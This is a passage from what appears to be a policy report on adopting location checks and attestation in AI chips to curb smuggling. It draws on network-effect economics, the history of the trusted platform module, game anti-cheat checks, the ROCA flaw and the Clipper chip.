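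The designer may still not act, because in the model the benefits go to chip owners while the designer bears costs of its own. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that economists have overstated problems like this one, because owners and contracts can often resolve them. For example, a cloud company can offer a discount to customers who accept the check, or several companies can sign an agreement to adopt it together.

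Their criticism partly applies to AI chips, because the seven companies that design or own most of them can negotiate. Competition law may hinder an agreement, though Katz and Shapiro mention antitrust exemptions as one way to make such agreements easier to reach. A contract among the seven would not bind smugglers, and it would leave out much of the benefit, because the US government and its allies would gain from less smuggling but would not be parties to the contract.

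### Four effects on AI chips

The model uses a single term for everything that depends on other adopters. With AI chips, other adopters have at least four separate effects, which do not all work in the same direction. These effects can change the next actor's reason to adopt, the mechanism's ability to stop diversion, or both.

| As adoption spreads | Next actor's reason to adopt | Power to stop diversion |
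|---|---|---|
| More attesting chips attract more services that check them | Positive | Slightly positive |
| Wider coverage deters diversion | Negative if coverage is hidden; positive if it is visible | Positive if coverage is hidden; near zero if it is visible |
| Ungoverned substitutes draw buyers away | Mostly negative | Negative |
| Software tied to one maker's chips slows that escape | Positive | Positive, for as long as it lasts |

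Chip owners want customers, insurers and regulators who will accept an attestation, and those parties want chips that can produce one. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) studies platforms that have to attract two groups who each want the other. For example, video game console makers need players to attract developers and games to attract players. They often sell the console at a loss and earn the money back from developers.

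In Rochet and Tirole's basic model, the volume of transactions equals participation on one side multiplied by participation on the other. Suppose that 80 per cent of chips have attestation enabled and 10 per cent of the parties who might check them do so. In that case, 8 per cent of the possible checks take place. Enabling attestation on every remaining chip would raise that to 10 per cent, while doubling the number of checkers would raise it to 16. Nvidia already gives chip owners Fleet Intelligence for free. If the model applies here, it would gain more by helping the parties who might check, for example with software they could run without Nvidia's servers.

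A later paper, Rochet and Tirole's *Two-Sided Markets* (2005), separates joining a platform from using it. People who carry a payment card but always pay in cash have joined, but they do nothing for shopkeepers. Similarly, an owner who installs an attestation program but shows the results to nobody has joined without benefiting anyone on the other side. The paper also explains that it makes no difference which side the platform charges if the two sides deal with each other and can adjust their own price at no cost, because they will pass the charge on. A large AI developer that rents thousands of chips can settle in its contract who pays for attestation, but someone who rents one chip for an afternoon can't, so subsidizing the right side matters more for small rentals.

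Buyers who dislike the mechanism may choose a rival's chip without it. If those rivals could also adopt the mechanism, an adopter loses fewer sales as more of them do. Suppose that an adopter loses 2 in sales when no rival has adopted and nothing when all have. If adopting costs 6, the lost sales raise the share of designers that must adopt before the next one gains by adopting from 50 to 67 per cent. This makes adoption harder to start, but a rule that covers all the designers at once removes the loss.

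A rival that will never adopt, such as Huawei, is a harder problem. Every buyer who switches to Huawei makes its chips more attractive to programmers, whose new software attracts further buyers. This is Katz and Shapiro's indirect effect, here benefiting the substitute. If the loss now grows with coverage and reaches 2 when every other designer has adopted, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, and even the smallest defection causes adoption to unravel. The sizes are invented, but they show that a moderate loss to an outside rival can cancel a network effect four times as large.

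Substitution also weakens the mechanism among the buyers who remain, because those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch to other chips. Coverage measured on the remaining chips could therefore look better while the mechanism detects less.

Much AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which Nvidia supports only on its own chips. A buyer who objects to a location check on those chips has to weigh it against the cost of rewriting and retesting code for another chip. As long as that cost outweighs the objection, the buyer stays with Nvidia and the mechanism still covers them. The mechanism therefore benefits from a network effect that the chips already have.

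Software lock-in does little for a small designer, whose customers have less to give up by leaving. It also weakens when somebody builds an adapter, as Honeywell did against IBM. Katz and Shapiro find that the firm with the smaller network has the stronger incentive to build one. Huawei's position in China suggests that buyers do switch when they can't easily get Nvidia's chips, even if they have to rewrite their software. CUDA probably means that few buyers would leave over a mechanism for some years, but a designer or government that made the mechanism too burdensome would shorten that period.

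### Deterrence, and why it depends on secrecy

The remaining effect, deterrence, can be strong at low coverage. Suppose, again for illustration, that a smuggler diverts 100 chips, that 10 per cent of all chips are covered, and that the check has a 20 per cent chance of catching each covered chip. The chance of catching any given chip is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13 per cent, which leaves an 87 per cent chance of at least one detection. One detection may be enough, because investigators can then trace the sale and ask about the rest of the order.

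Most of this protection comes at low levels of coverage, and there is no threshold that coverage must reach first. Coverage of 1 per cent would give an 18 per cent chance of a detection, while raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent would increase that chance only from 87 to 98 per cent. The check is also better at catching large smugglers than small ones. At 10 per cent coverage, someone who diverts ten chips faces an 18 per cent chance of detection instead of 87 per cent.

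This result holds only if the smuggler can't tell which chips are covered. A smuggler who can will take all 100 from the uncovered 90 per cent, and the chance of detection is zero. Partial knowledge helps the smuggler nearly as much, since spotting and avoiding nine out of ten covered chips cuts the chance of detection to about 20 per cent. Visible coverage therefore shifts diversion to uncovered chips and hardly reduces it until those chips become scarce.

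The calculation also assumes that covered chips are scattered at random. In practice, owners enable a mechanism on all of their machines or on none. If the smuggler's 100 chips come from a single buyer, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are covered and a 90 per cent chance that none are. The chance of detecting any of them therefore falls to about 10 per cent, even though the expected number of detected chips is still two.

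Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, measured how car owners who install Lojack affect other people. Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. The paper contrasts it with visible precautions such as deadbolts and barbed wire, which may only send criminals to a neighbour. Thieves can't tell which cars have Lojack, so installing it does not make the owner's car less likely to be stolen. Any fall in the overall theft rate therefore benefits others.

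Lojack was introduced first in Massachusetts in 1986, then in South Florida in 1988, and served 12 markets by December 1994. Ayres and Levitt found that its arrival coincided with a sharp fall in car theft while other crimes hardly changed, so a general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation. After its introduction, theft rates fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. These are changes over time, so Lojack may not have caused all of them.

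Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional Lojack, a tracker hidden in a car, brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. Buyers received less than a tenth of those benefits, so too few people bought one. Hidden trackers also give the next person a reason not to buy, because the existing ones already protect every car in the city. Visible locks give the next person a reason to buy, because thieves turn to cars without them. Hidden trackers therefore need a subsidy or a rule more than visible locks do, even though they deter more theft.

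The comparison with AI chips fails in an important way, because a car's owner hides the tracker from a thief, while in chip smuggling the owner is often the one who diverts the chip. A shell company knows whether it installed the monitoring software, so an opt-in mechanism is highly visible to the people it is meant to deter. A designer could hide a tracker from the chip's owner, but this would be the backdoor that foreign buyers already fear.

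A better way to keep smugglers uncertain is to tell every buyer about the function but keep secret which chips will be checked. Every chip would have the same published function, and the regulator would choose at random which chips to investigate closely. A smuggler could read the whole design and still not know which chips to avoid. Nearly every chip would need the function, but the regulator would need to investigate only a few closely.

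### What silence means

Honest chip owners who haven't adopted the mechanisms also make cheating harder to detect. Ozment and Schechter describe this problem for email. If only some honest senders sign their messages, a recipient can't tell whether an unsigned message is forged. The recipient must either reject all unsigned messages, including honest ones, or accept them and let forgeries through.

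A chip's failure to answer a location check is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose, for example, that smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips, and that the diverted chips never answer.

| Honest chips that answer | Silent chips | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,500 | 2% |
| 90% | 10,900 | 9% |
| 99% | 1,990 | 50% |

A regulator with few inspectors can do little with a list on which 98 per cent of the entries are innocent. By this reasoning, the check becomes very useful only when almost everyone takes part.

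That conclusion changes if the regulator knows which chips should respond. Ozment and Schechter suggested that internet sites could publish signed statements that they used authentication, so that a missing signature from one of them would be suspicious. They wanted to put the statements in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses, protected by its security extensions, DNSSEC. For exported chips, sales records could serve the same purpose. If the buyer of 500 chips promised to keep the check running, a missing response from any of them needs an explanation, even if no other chips take part. A chip that responded every day for six months and then stopped is suspicious for the same reason.

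DNSSEC's own record is a reason for caution. Ozment and Schechter expected software subsidies, a partial mandate and bundled features to be enough for widespread adoption among those who would benefit. Eighteen years later, APNIC, the regional internet registry for the Asia-Pacific, published *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), which described DNSSEC as a technology that had never quite succeeded or gone away. According to the article, such technologies are stuck in "a protracted state of partial adoption", sometimes for so long that the original reasons for them no longer apply.

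### Whether a mechanism needs critical mass at all

Partial adoption can last because many technologies have no tipping point. If the network in the illustration adds only 2*x* and the cost is 3, a quarter of the actors adopt even when no one else has. Others then join them until adoption reaches 50 per cent. Adoption returns to that level from any starting point, even 100 per cent. A temporary push therefore has no lasting effect on the adoption of such a technology, which changes permanently only if costs or benefits do.

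A mechanism therefore needs critical mass if nobody gains enough to adopt alone and if each new adopter brings in, on average, more than one other. In the model, the second condition holds when the network benefit at full adoption is larger than the spread in the actors' own benefits. If the spread is 4, for example, a network benefit of 8 meets the condition but a benefit of 2 does not. Both numbers are hard to measure. The first condition is usually simple to check, because it holds if the actor with the most to gain would not adopt knowing that nobody else ever would.

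The Secure Shell protocol (SSH), which lets administrators control a distant computer over an encrypted connection, became widely used even though its rival, telnet, was well entrenched. In *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, Rosasco and Larochelle found that network effects did little to hold it back. SSH did the same job as telnet and was easier to use. Ozment and Schechter point out that an organisation could also get nearly the full benefit at once by switching its own computers. They add that adoption within organisations need not spread further. Companies adopted IPsec, another encryption protocol, to connect their staff to their own networks, but this did not lead to wider use between organisations.

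A location check required for an export licence is also useful before other buyers adopt it. The buyer gets chips it could not otherwise have, and the regulator knows which chips should respond to the check. Confidential computing is useful early too, since one customer with private data and one cloud company can use it together. Attestations meant for many outside services are not, because no service is ready to read them when the first owner produces one.

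Metering is harder to classify because the number of adopters it needs depends on its purpose. A developer that wants to prove a claim about one training run needs meters only on the chips used in that run. Restraint among rivals requires wider adoption because, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, an organisation that suspects its competitors of breaking a rule may fear falling behind if it follows the rule itself. To ease that fear, each developer needs to see that its strongest rivals are metered and have no large stock of unmetered chips. States that want to limit one another's training would need the same assurance. The critical mass may be only a handful of actors, but they would have to account for nearly all of their chips.

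## What happened to the trusted platform module

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardised security component in personal computers and servers. It stores cryptographic keys and can attest to how the machine started, much as an H100 attests to its firmware. Supporters of on-chip governance often cite it as a precedent. In 2024, for example, CNAS pointed out that many multiplayer video games already used TPMs to prevent cheating.

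The trusted platform module (TPM), a precedent for governance mechanisms in AI chips, came into use slowly. The computer industry published its first TPM specification in 2001, and Microsoft required a TPM in new Windows models only from 2016. In November 2025, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, one of the best-selling game series, began to check players' TPMs from a remote server. For much of the time between 2001 and 2025, hundreds of millions of computers contained a TPM that hardly anyone used.

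### How a TPM vouches for a computer

When a computer with a TPM starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM does not store every hash separately. It combines each new one with the value already in a register:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Software can add to a register in this way, but it cannot set the register to an arbitrary value. A malicious program that was recorded before it ran therefore cannot erase that record afterwards. A remote check follows much the same steps as on an H100, but the registers hold only combined values, so the verifier also needs the machine's log of individual measurements.

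The registers are also useful without an outside verifier. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, can use the TPM to release the disk's key only if the registers hold the expected values. A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read its data. In both uses, the TPM only records values and responds to requests. It cannot stop a bad program from starting, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) explains in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024).

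### An alliance in which any member could say no

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance on 11 October 1999. Their press release, *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (1999), survives because Perry Metzger forwarded it to a cryptography mailing list that day. FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, dates the alliance to January 1999, so the companies may have worked together for some months before announcing it.

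They aimed to have a proposal by the second half of 2000, and a public draft appeared that August. Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001) reported the release of version 1.0 at the end of January 2001. IBM had already been selling business PCs with a security chip since 1999, according to Spooner (2005) in eWeek.

In April 2003, more than two years after the specification came out, IBM was still the only company selling products that supported it, Tech Monitor reported. The alliance had about 200 members by then, and each could delay or block a decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Staying In Control With Trusted Platform Modules*.

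On 8 April 2003 some of the members announced a successor, the Trusted Computing Group, which took over the existing specifications (Fisher 2003, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*). It started with 14 companies and gave decision-making rights to a few of them, called promoters. According to the group's own timeline, version 1.2 of the TPM followed in 2004, and by 2006 virtually every business computer from the 20 largest makers had a TPM. The group expected makers to ship about 20 million TPMs that year.

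The trusted platform module therefore spread from one supplier's business PCs to nearly all business PCs in about three years after the veto disappeared. The veto was probably not the only obstacle. *Benchmarking the True Random Number Generator of TPM Chips* (2010) attributes the slow start of version 1.1 to poor operating system support, incompatible drivers, and desktop motherboards for which buyers had to order the module separately.

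### Who the module was supposed to protect

Opposition began before a specification existed. In April 2000 an unnamed observer told The Register (2000) that the plan sounded like what the music industry, Hollywood and software monopolists might want. The observer worried that websites might turn away users who modified their operating systems. A company such as Red Hat could get a certificate for its version of Linux, but if a user recompiled the system's core, the software would no longer match the certificate.

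Microsoft made this worry more concrete in 2002 with Palladium, a plan to run selected programs in a protected part of the PC that other software could not read or alter. Microsoft described Palladium as a separate project that complemented the alliance's work, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Latest Security Plan*. Critics mostly treated Palladium and the alliance's work as a single project.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, wrote the best-known critique, a list of questions and answers that he first published in 2002. He argued that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to software companies and publishers. A music shop could refuse to send a song to any computer that did not attest that it was running a player that prevented copying. A word processor could encrypt documents so that no rival's program could open them. Its supplier could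 then charge business customers more, because switching to a rival would mean converting their archives or leaving them behind.

Anderson also expected the argument that owners could switch the feature off. He replied that they could, but that the programs and services that relied on it would then stop working.

The designers' answers included owner control and opt-in use. The 1999 press release promised the owner "complete control over information contained by the system". In 2005 the Trusted Computing Group recommended that a TPM stay off unless its owner chose to turn it on.

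The third answer concerned privacy. Every TPM has a unique key, which could be used to track the machine. In the first remote attestation scheme, a trusted third party certified separate keys for signing reports, but that party could still link them to the machine. The designers then added Direct Anonymous Attestation, which *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes as a group signature scheme. With it, a TPM can prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is.

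In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, proposed a further concession, an "owner override" that would let owners make their TPMs sign false reports. Publishers could then no longer use the reports to exclude anyone. The Trusted Computing Group did not adopt the proposal, so a TPM's owner may decline to provide a report but isn't supposed to be able to falsify one.

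The owner of an AI chip faces the same bargain with a location check if the regulator treats a missing response as a failure. An owner override would make the check useless. Full anonymity would too, because the regulator has to match the responding chip to a sales record.

The fear that TPMs would enforce copy protection turned out to be mostly wrong. Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium, and BitLocker was the main part to reach customers. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, who called the idea "treacherous computing", accepted in 2015 that the TPMs then in PCs were not dangerous, because the industry had failed to make them work for copy protection. He later took a much more negative view of version 2.0. Anderson's point about the off switch has held up better, and PC gaming provided an example in 2025.

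### Hundreds of millions of modules, mostly unused

Making the TPM opt-in helped calm the privacy dispute, but it also did a lot to keep TPMs out of use. *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, an NSA white paper from about 2011 hosted by the Trusted Computing Group, reports that some large PC makers shipped their machines with the TPM off, while others left it in various states, sometimes differing between their own product lines. Software developers could not count on a working TPM, so few wrote anything for it. An owner who wanted to use one might first have to find the right firmware menu, as the Asus *Notebook PC User Manual* instructs.

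The NSA concluded that the opt-in requirement had unintentionally hindered the use of more than 400 million TPMs shipped over eight years. It wanted makers to be able to ship them ready for use. Critics already distrusted the feature, so an intelligence agency was perhaps not the best advocate for it.

Figures for the number shipped vary. Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*, also from about 2011, gives more than 300 million. The Trusted Computing Group's timeline puts the total at nearly one billion in 2010. That figure may include more than PCs, because a similar claim by the group, cited by SC Media, covers network equipment and embedded systems. It also counts devices with either a TPM or a self-encrypting drive. For computers alone, 300 to 400 million looks more likely.

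The share in use is much less certain. Dark Reading found that nobody could count how many TPMs were switched on. Stephen Sprague, chief executive of Wave Systems, put the industry consensus at no more than 1 to 2 per cent in use. That would be 4 to 8 million out of 400 million TPMs. Wave Systems sold TPM software and advice, so Sprague had a reason to stress how many TPMs were unused, but a low figure also reflected badly on the product. One of the larger deployments at the time was at PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had started to roll out TPM use on 30,000 machines for a workforce of 150,000.

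People in the industry disagreed about why TPMs were so rarely used. Sprague blamed ignorance, saying that in nine meetings out of ten his company had to tell customers they already owned TPMs. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, thought the whole approach was out of date, because employees increasingly chose their own devices and would not accept ones their employer had locked down. BitLocker gave owners a good reason to use a TPM, but it reached only the business and premium editions of Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007. Users had to switch it on, and KuppingerCole's *TPM: Why Is This Technology So Rarely Used* reports that few did. Apple built TPMs into its computers from 2006 to 2009 and then stopped.

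In the terms used for AI chips, the presence of TPMs in business PCs was close to 100 per cent, but their use was near 1 per cent. If presence alone could start a self-sustaining spread, TPMs had surely passed the critical mass needed for it.

### A large buyer asks for modules it cannot yet use

On 3 July 2007, a US Department of Defense memo, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*, required every part of the department to buy new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers with TPM version 1.2 or later where available. An office that bought a machine without a TPM when one was available had to give its security authority a written justification.

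The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains that it was buying TPMs because many future software products would use them. BitLocker, the most obvious such product already on sale, had not passed the government's cryptography tests, so staff were not supposed to use it for the data that the memo covered. The department asked its offices to report their progress on encryption in steps of 25 per cent, but the memo set no similar targets for using the TPMs.

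The rule may not have changed the market much. According to the same document, TPMs were already standard on most new computers, and some of the armed services already required them. Old machines did not need one. The memo probably did more to make a future requirement possible than to increase the number of TPMs.

Seventeen years later, the department still did not always check that offices used the TPMs they bought. Its security guides require TPM protection for passwords and encrypted disks on many computers. But the NSA's 2024 paper confirms that an office can satisfy the general TPM instruction just by buying the right devices. The NSA recommends other uses, such as monitoring changes in how machines start, but does not require them, partly because some could stop computers from working when they were needed for a mission.

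### Version 2.0 and the Chinese module

In 2009 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the TPM as an international standard. China's cryptography regulator had already published a specification for a rival in 2007, the trusted cryptography module, which did a similar job with Chinese algorithms. The Chinese government did not want the security of its computers to depend on foreign cryptography, and it restricted imports of products that contained it.

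Version 1.2 of the TPM supported only RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for hashes, according to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*. So a PC maker that wanted to sell one model everywhere had to leave out the TPM or fit a different part in some countries.

The Trusted Computing Group released version 2.0 of the trusted platform module specification in 2014, and ISO adopted it the following year. Commands in version 2.0 identify algorithms by numbers from a public registry, so the same commands work with different algorithms. The registry includes China's SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. Manufacturers can include whichever algorithms a country requires. According to Microsoft's guidance, version 2.0 may spare PC makers from making exceptions for certain countries. The Trusted Computing Group has also assigned vendor numbers to Chinese companies such as Nationz.

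Because TPMs share a set of commands, a verifier in Washington can read the format of a report from a Chinese TPM, but it still has to decide whether to trust the company that certified the TPM's key.

### Microsoft changes the default

Working TPMs finally reached most new PCs because Microsoft, which sold the operating system, required them. From 28 July 2016, every new model of Windows PC had to contain TPM 2.0 and have it on by default. Until then, TPMs had been mostly a feature of business PCs, according to CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016). Microsoft enforced the rule through its hardware certification programme, which PC makers could hardly leave.

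Compliance also cost PC makers little, because the rule allowed a TPM that ran as firmware on the main processor instead of a separate chip, and Intel and AMD both offered firmware TPMs. Microsoft had turned an opt-in feature into a default without asking PC owners to do anything.

The rule applied only to new models and major updates of old ones, so makers could keep selling existing models. TPMs also remained optional in most configurations of Windows Server 2016. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially runs only on machines with TPM 2.0, which extended the pressure to PCs already in use. When Microsoft ended routine support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, about two in five Windows PCs were still running it, by StatCounter's estimate from web traffic. Some of those PCs had no suitable TPM, and the owners of others had not bothered to upgrade.

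How long adoption took depends on which event counts as the end:

| Event | Date | Years since version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all new business PCs from the largest makers have a TPM | 2006 | About 5 |
| New Windows models must have a TPM that is on by default | July 2016 | 15.5 |
| The only consumer version of Windows with routine support requires a TPM | October 2025 | 24.7 |
| *Call of Duty* begins remote attestation on PCs | November 2025 | 24.8 |

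The second row gives the best figure for near-universal presence in new PCs of all kinds, though the true figure is a little higher because older models stayed on sale.

### The price of a shared supplier

Fifteen months after Microsoft's rule took effect, a group of researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, announced a flaw in TPMs and smart cards from Infineon. They called it ROCA. RSA keys depend on two large secret prime numbers, which a chip should choose almost at random. To save time, Infineon's software chose only primes of the form

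*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* vary. This leaves far fewer candidates than there should be. An attacker who had nothing but the public key could work out the private one. For a common key length, 2,048 bits, the researchers estimated that this would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or about $40,000 of rented computing in 2017. That is too expensive for reading a stranger's laptop but cheap for forging an important signature.

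The flawed software had been in use since at least 2012, including in products that had passed official security certification. When the researchers went public, they had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the real number could be a hundred to a thousand times higher. Nobody seems to have published a count of the affected TPMs.

Repair was slow because Infineon, the PC makers and the computers' owners each had to act. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, and the public learned of it in October. Infineon wrote new firmware, but each PC maker had to adapt and release it for its own models. Owners then had to install it, often manually, and replace the keys that the old firmware had generated. Estonia, which had used the chips in about 750,000 national identity cards, suspended the cards' certificates in November 2017 until their holders updated them.

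Nvidia supplies a larger share of AI computing power than Infineon did of TPMs, so a similar mistake could undermine attestation on most of the world's AI chips at once. Some of the repair would be easier for Nvidia, because it writes its own firmware and a few large customers run most of the chips. But Nvidia burns each device key into fuses during manufacture, so if the factory generated those keys badly, no update could replace them.

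### Games that turn away a failing PC

Video games were among the first consumer products to deny service to PCs whose security hardware was not in the required state. Riot Games began requiring a TPM for its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021. Two much larger game launches with similar requirements followed in late 2025.

EA's *Battlefield 6* requires Secure Boot, a related feature that lets a PC start only software with an approved signature. Secure Boot does not need a TPM, and EA listed TPM 2.0 as a system requirement but did not enforce it at first. During the game's open test, the share of PC players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5 to 92.5 per cent, according to *Battlefield 6 – Anticheat Update*, by the community manager EA_Leeuw. If the same people were playing throughout, four in five of those who had it off turned it on within weeks. However, players who refused may have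 left, which would also raise the percentage. After launch, 1.5 per cent of PC players could not turn it on.

The share of matches unaffected by cheaters rose from 93.1 to nearly 98 per cent during the same test. EA was improving its other defences at the time, so the rise wasn't all due to Secure Boot.

*Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* went further and used the TPM in the way critics had feared in 2000. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) announced that PC players would need TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot from 14 November 2025. Many games check these settings on the player's PC, where cheating software can fake the answer, but Activision has Microsoft's servers verify them. In December Activision extended the requirement to its free game *Warzone*.

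Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026) describes the later consequences of failing the check. From June 2026, players who fail can play only on one map in *Black Ops 7* and in a casual mode in *Warzone*, and they are matched only with other players who have failed. If one member of a group fails, the whole group does. This rule creates a network effect, because it gives a player's friends a reason to get the problem fixed.

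Activision says that only a small group of players fails the check, but gives no number. It also admits that some honest players fail. Certain versions of AMD's firmware TPM return an error during the check, and only the hardware makers can supply the fix. Nobody appears to publish how many of the world's TPMs produce reports that a remote party checks, whether or not games are counted.

Attestation has spread more slowly where no single company controls both the service and the list of acceptable software. The NSA found in 2024 that few vendors published the hashes their products should produce, and that no finished product could check machines continuously and decide whether to let them onto a network. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) recorded the traffic between virtual machines and their TPMs for 2020 to 2025 versions of systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems. They found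 that the measurements differed widely between versions and that some changes were undocumented. These inconsistencies made remote attestation unreliable on the affected systems and could stop encrypted disks from unlocking.

Nvidia has an advantage here because it writes the GPU's firmware and publishes the expected hashes. It does not have this advantage for claims about a customer's own training software, because somebody else would have to supply the reference values.

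### How far the comparison holds

CNAS cited the use of TPMs by games as evidence that mechanisms like those proposed for AI chips are already common. This use does show that a company can check security chips in its customers' machines and act on the results at large scale. The two cases differ in several ways that affect whether AI chips would follow the same course.

| | TPMs in PCs | AI chips | Easier case |
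|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Hundreds of millions | Five companies own 71 per cent of computing power | AI chips |
| Cost per device | A few dollars at most; almost nothing in firmware | Under $1 a year for ping-based location checks | Similar |
| Who benefits | The owner from disk encryption; other players from game checks | Mostly governments from location checks | TPMs |
| Replacement | PCs often stay in use for well over five years | About four years for new chips to spread widely | AI chips |
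| Is the owner the party being checked? | No for disk encryption; yes for games | Yes | TPMs, except in games |

The cost for AI chips comes from IAPS estimates of $1 million for a firmware update and up to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Spread over the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, that is up to about 68 cents each in the first year. This figure excludes the operators' own work, and tamper-resistant hardware would cost far more. Neither the TPM nor the AI chip mechanism has had to overcome a high price per device, so cost does not explain why owners left their TPMs switched off.

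The small number of buyers matters mainly because there are also few suppliers. A TPM needed work from a chipmaker, a PC maker, a firmware writer and Microsoft before it was useful. Nvidia does most of these jobs itself, and it put a device key in every Hopper and Blackwell GPU without waiting for a standards body. The 15 years that TPMs took are therefore a poor guide to how long a mechanism would take to get into AI chips.

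The years TPMs spent switched off are a better warning. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is opt-in, as TPMs were from 2005. Microsoft ended the opt-in period on PCs by changing the default. A chip designer could do the same more quickly by updating the firmware on chips already sold and changing the factory setting on new ones.

A default would not be enough for location checks, because the owner may want to cheat. BitLocker is a weak precedent because it protects the owner from a thief, so the owner wants it to work. The games are a much closer precedent, since some players would gladly fake the result.

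Cheating at a game is worth much less than smuggling, however. In 2010 the researcher Christopher Tarnovsky extracted secrets from an Infineon TPM after about six months of work with a probe inside the chip. Few people would put in that much effort to cheat at *Call of Duty*. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would be worth $72 million at $30,000 each, enough to pay for a very good laboratory to extract keys. The smuggler would still need a separate key for every chip, so the cost of each additional key matters more than the cost of the first.

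Activision also has leverage over its players that a chip supplier lacks. Players need its servers for every match, so it can immediately shut out anyone whose PC fails the check. An AI chip can run for years with no connection to its maker, though the supplier can withhold firmware updates and repairs and refuse the next order. That threat would matter to a neocloud that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but not to a shell company that intends to buy once and disappear.

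## What happened to other security hardware

Governments, chipmakers and payment companies have tried to spread many other mechanisms that build a check or limit into a device. The six below, introduced between 1993 and 2021, differ in who made the decision, who paid, who benefited, and what ended or completed adoption.

### A government buys its own standard

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it instead. Blaze, who worked in AT&T's research laboratories at the time, recounts these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

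Each Clipper chip contained a unique key, and two government agencies would each hold one part of a copy, an arrangement officials called key escrow. Every encrypted call carried its own key, locked with the chip's key. Police with a court order could collect both parts of the chip's key, unlock the call's key and listen.

The US government tried to create a market for AT&T's telephone security devices with the Clipper chip by buying them itself. A February 1993 briefing, hosted by the privacy group EPIC, describes a plan to buy 9,000 of them at about $1,000 each. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in the series, including models without the chip, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). If the government bought all 9,000, other customers bought at most 6,000. Most of the government's devices sat unopened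 in storage for more than ten years, according to the caption of a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

An encrypted phone is useful only for calls to other encrypted phones, so a phone sitting in a warehouse gave nobody else a reason to buy one. The standard was also optional, even for federal agencies.

Export controls gave the government more leverage. In October 1996 it offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys, up from 40-bit, if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys. The longer keys were 2<sup>16</sup>, or about 65,000, times harder to guess. Eleven companies formed an alliance that month to work on such products, and it grew to more than 50. The vice president's office spoke of "a critical mass of companies". But joining required little commitment. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA was a founding member,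 later said that some members had joined only because they didn't want to refuse the government outright. Within a year he attacked the policy in the *New York Times*. The government dropped key escrow around the end of 1997.

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved, including officials, industry figures and campaigners. They conclude that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign sales probably decided the matter. Foreign customers had alternatives. In 1993, a trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and four-fifths of the people approached did not take part. Still, the explanation fits the timing, because the OECD declined to support key escrow in May 1997 and the European Commission rejected it that October.

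In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in Clipper that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. He thinks the market would have rejected Clipper anyway, because it required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free.

Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the start of the policy, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's forecast of lost sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association now makes a similar forecast about the Chip Security Act. Such a forecast can stop a policy even if it is wrong, because few officials can test it.

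### A serial number with no users

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would have a unique serial number that software could read. Intel made the decision alone and bore the cost. In a question-and-answer sheet that The Register published, Intel promised that companies could use the number to keep track of their computers and that it would add confidence to online shopping. Software publishers could also have used it to tie a program to one machine.

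The number was poorly suited to most of these purposes. Unlike an H100, which signs with its attestation key, the processor did not sign anything with the number, so a website could not tell a real number from an invented one. As IT World Canada pointed out, the number also identified a machine, while a shop wanted to identify a person.

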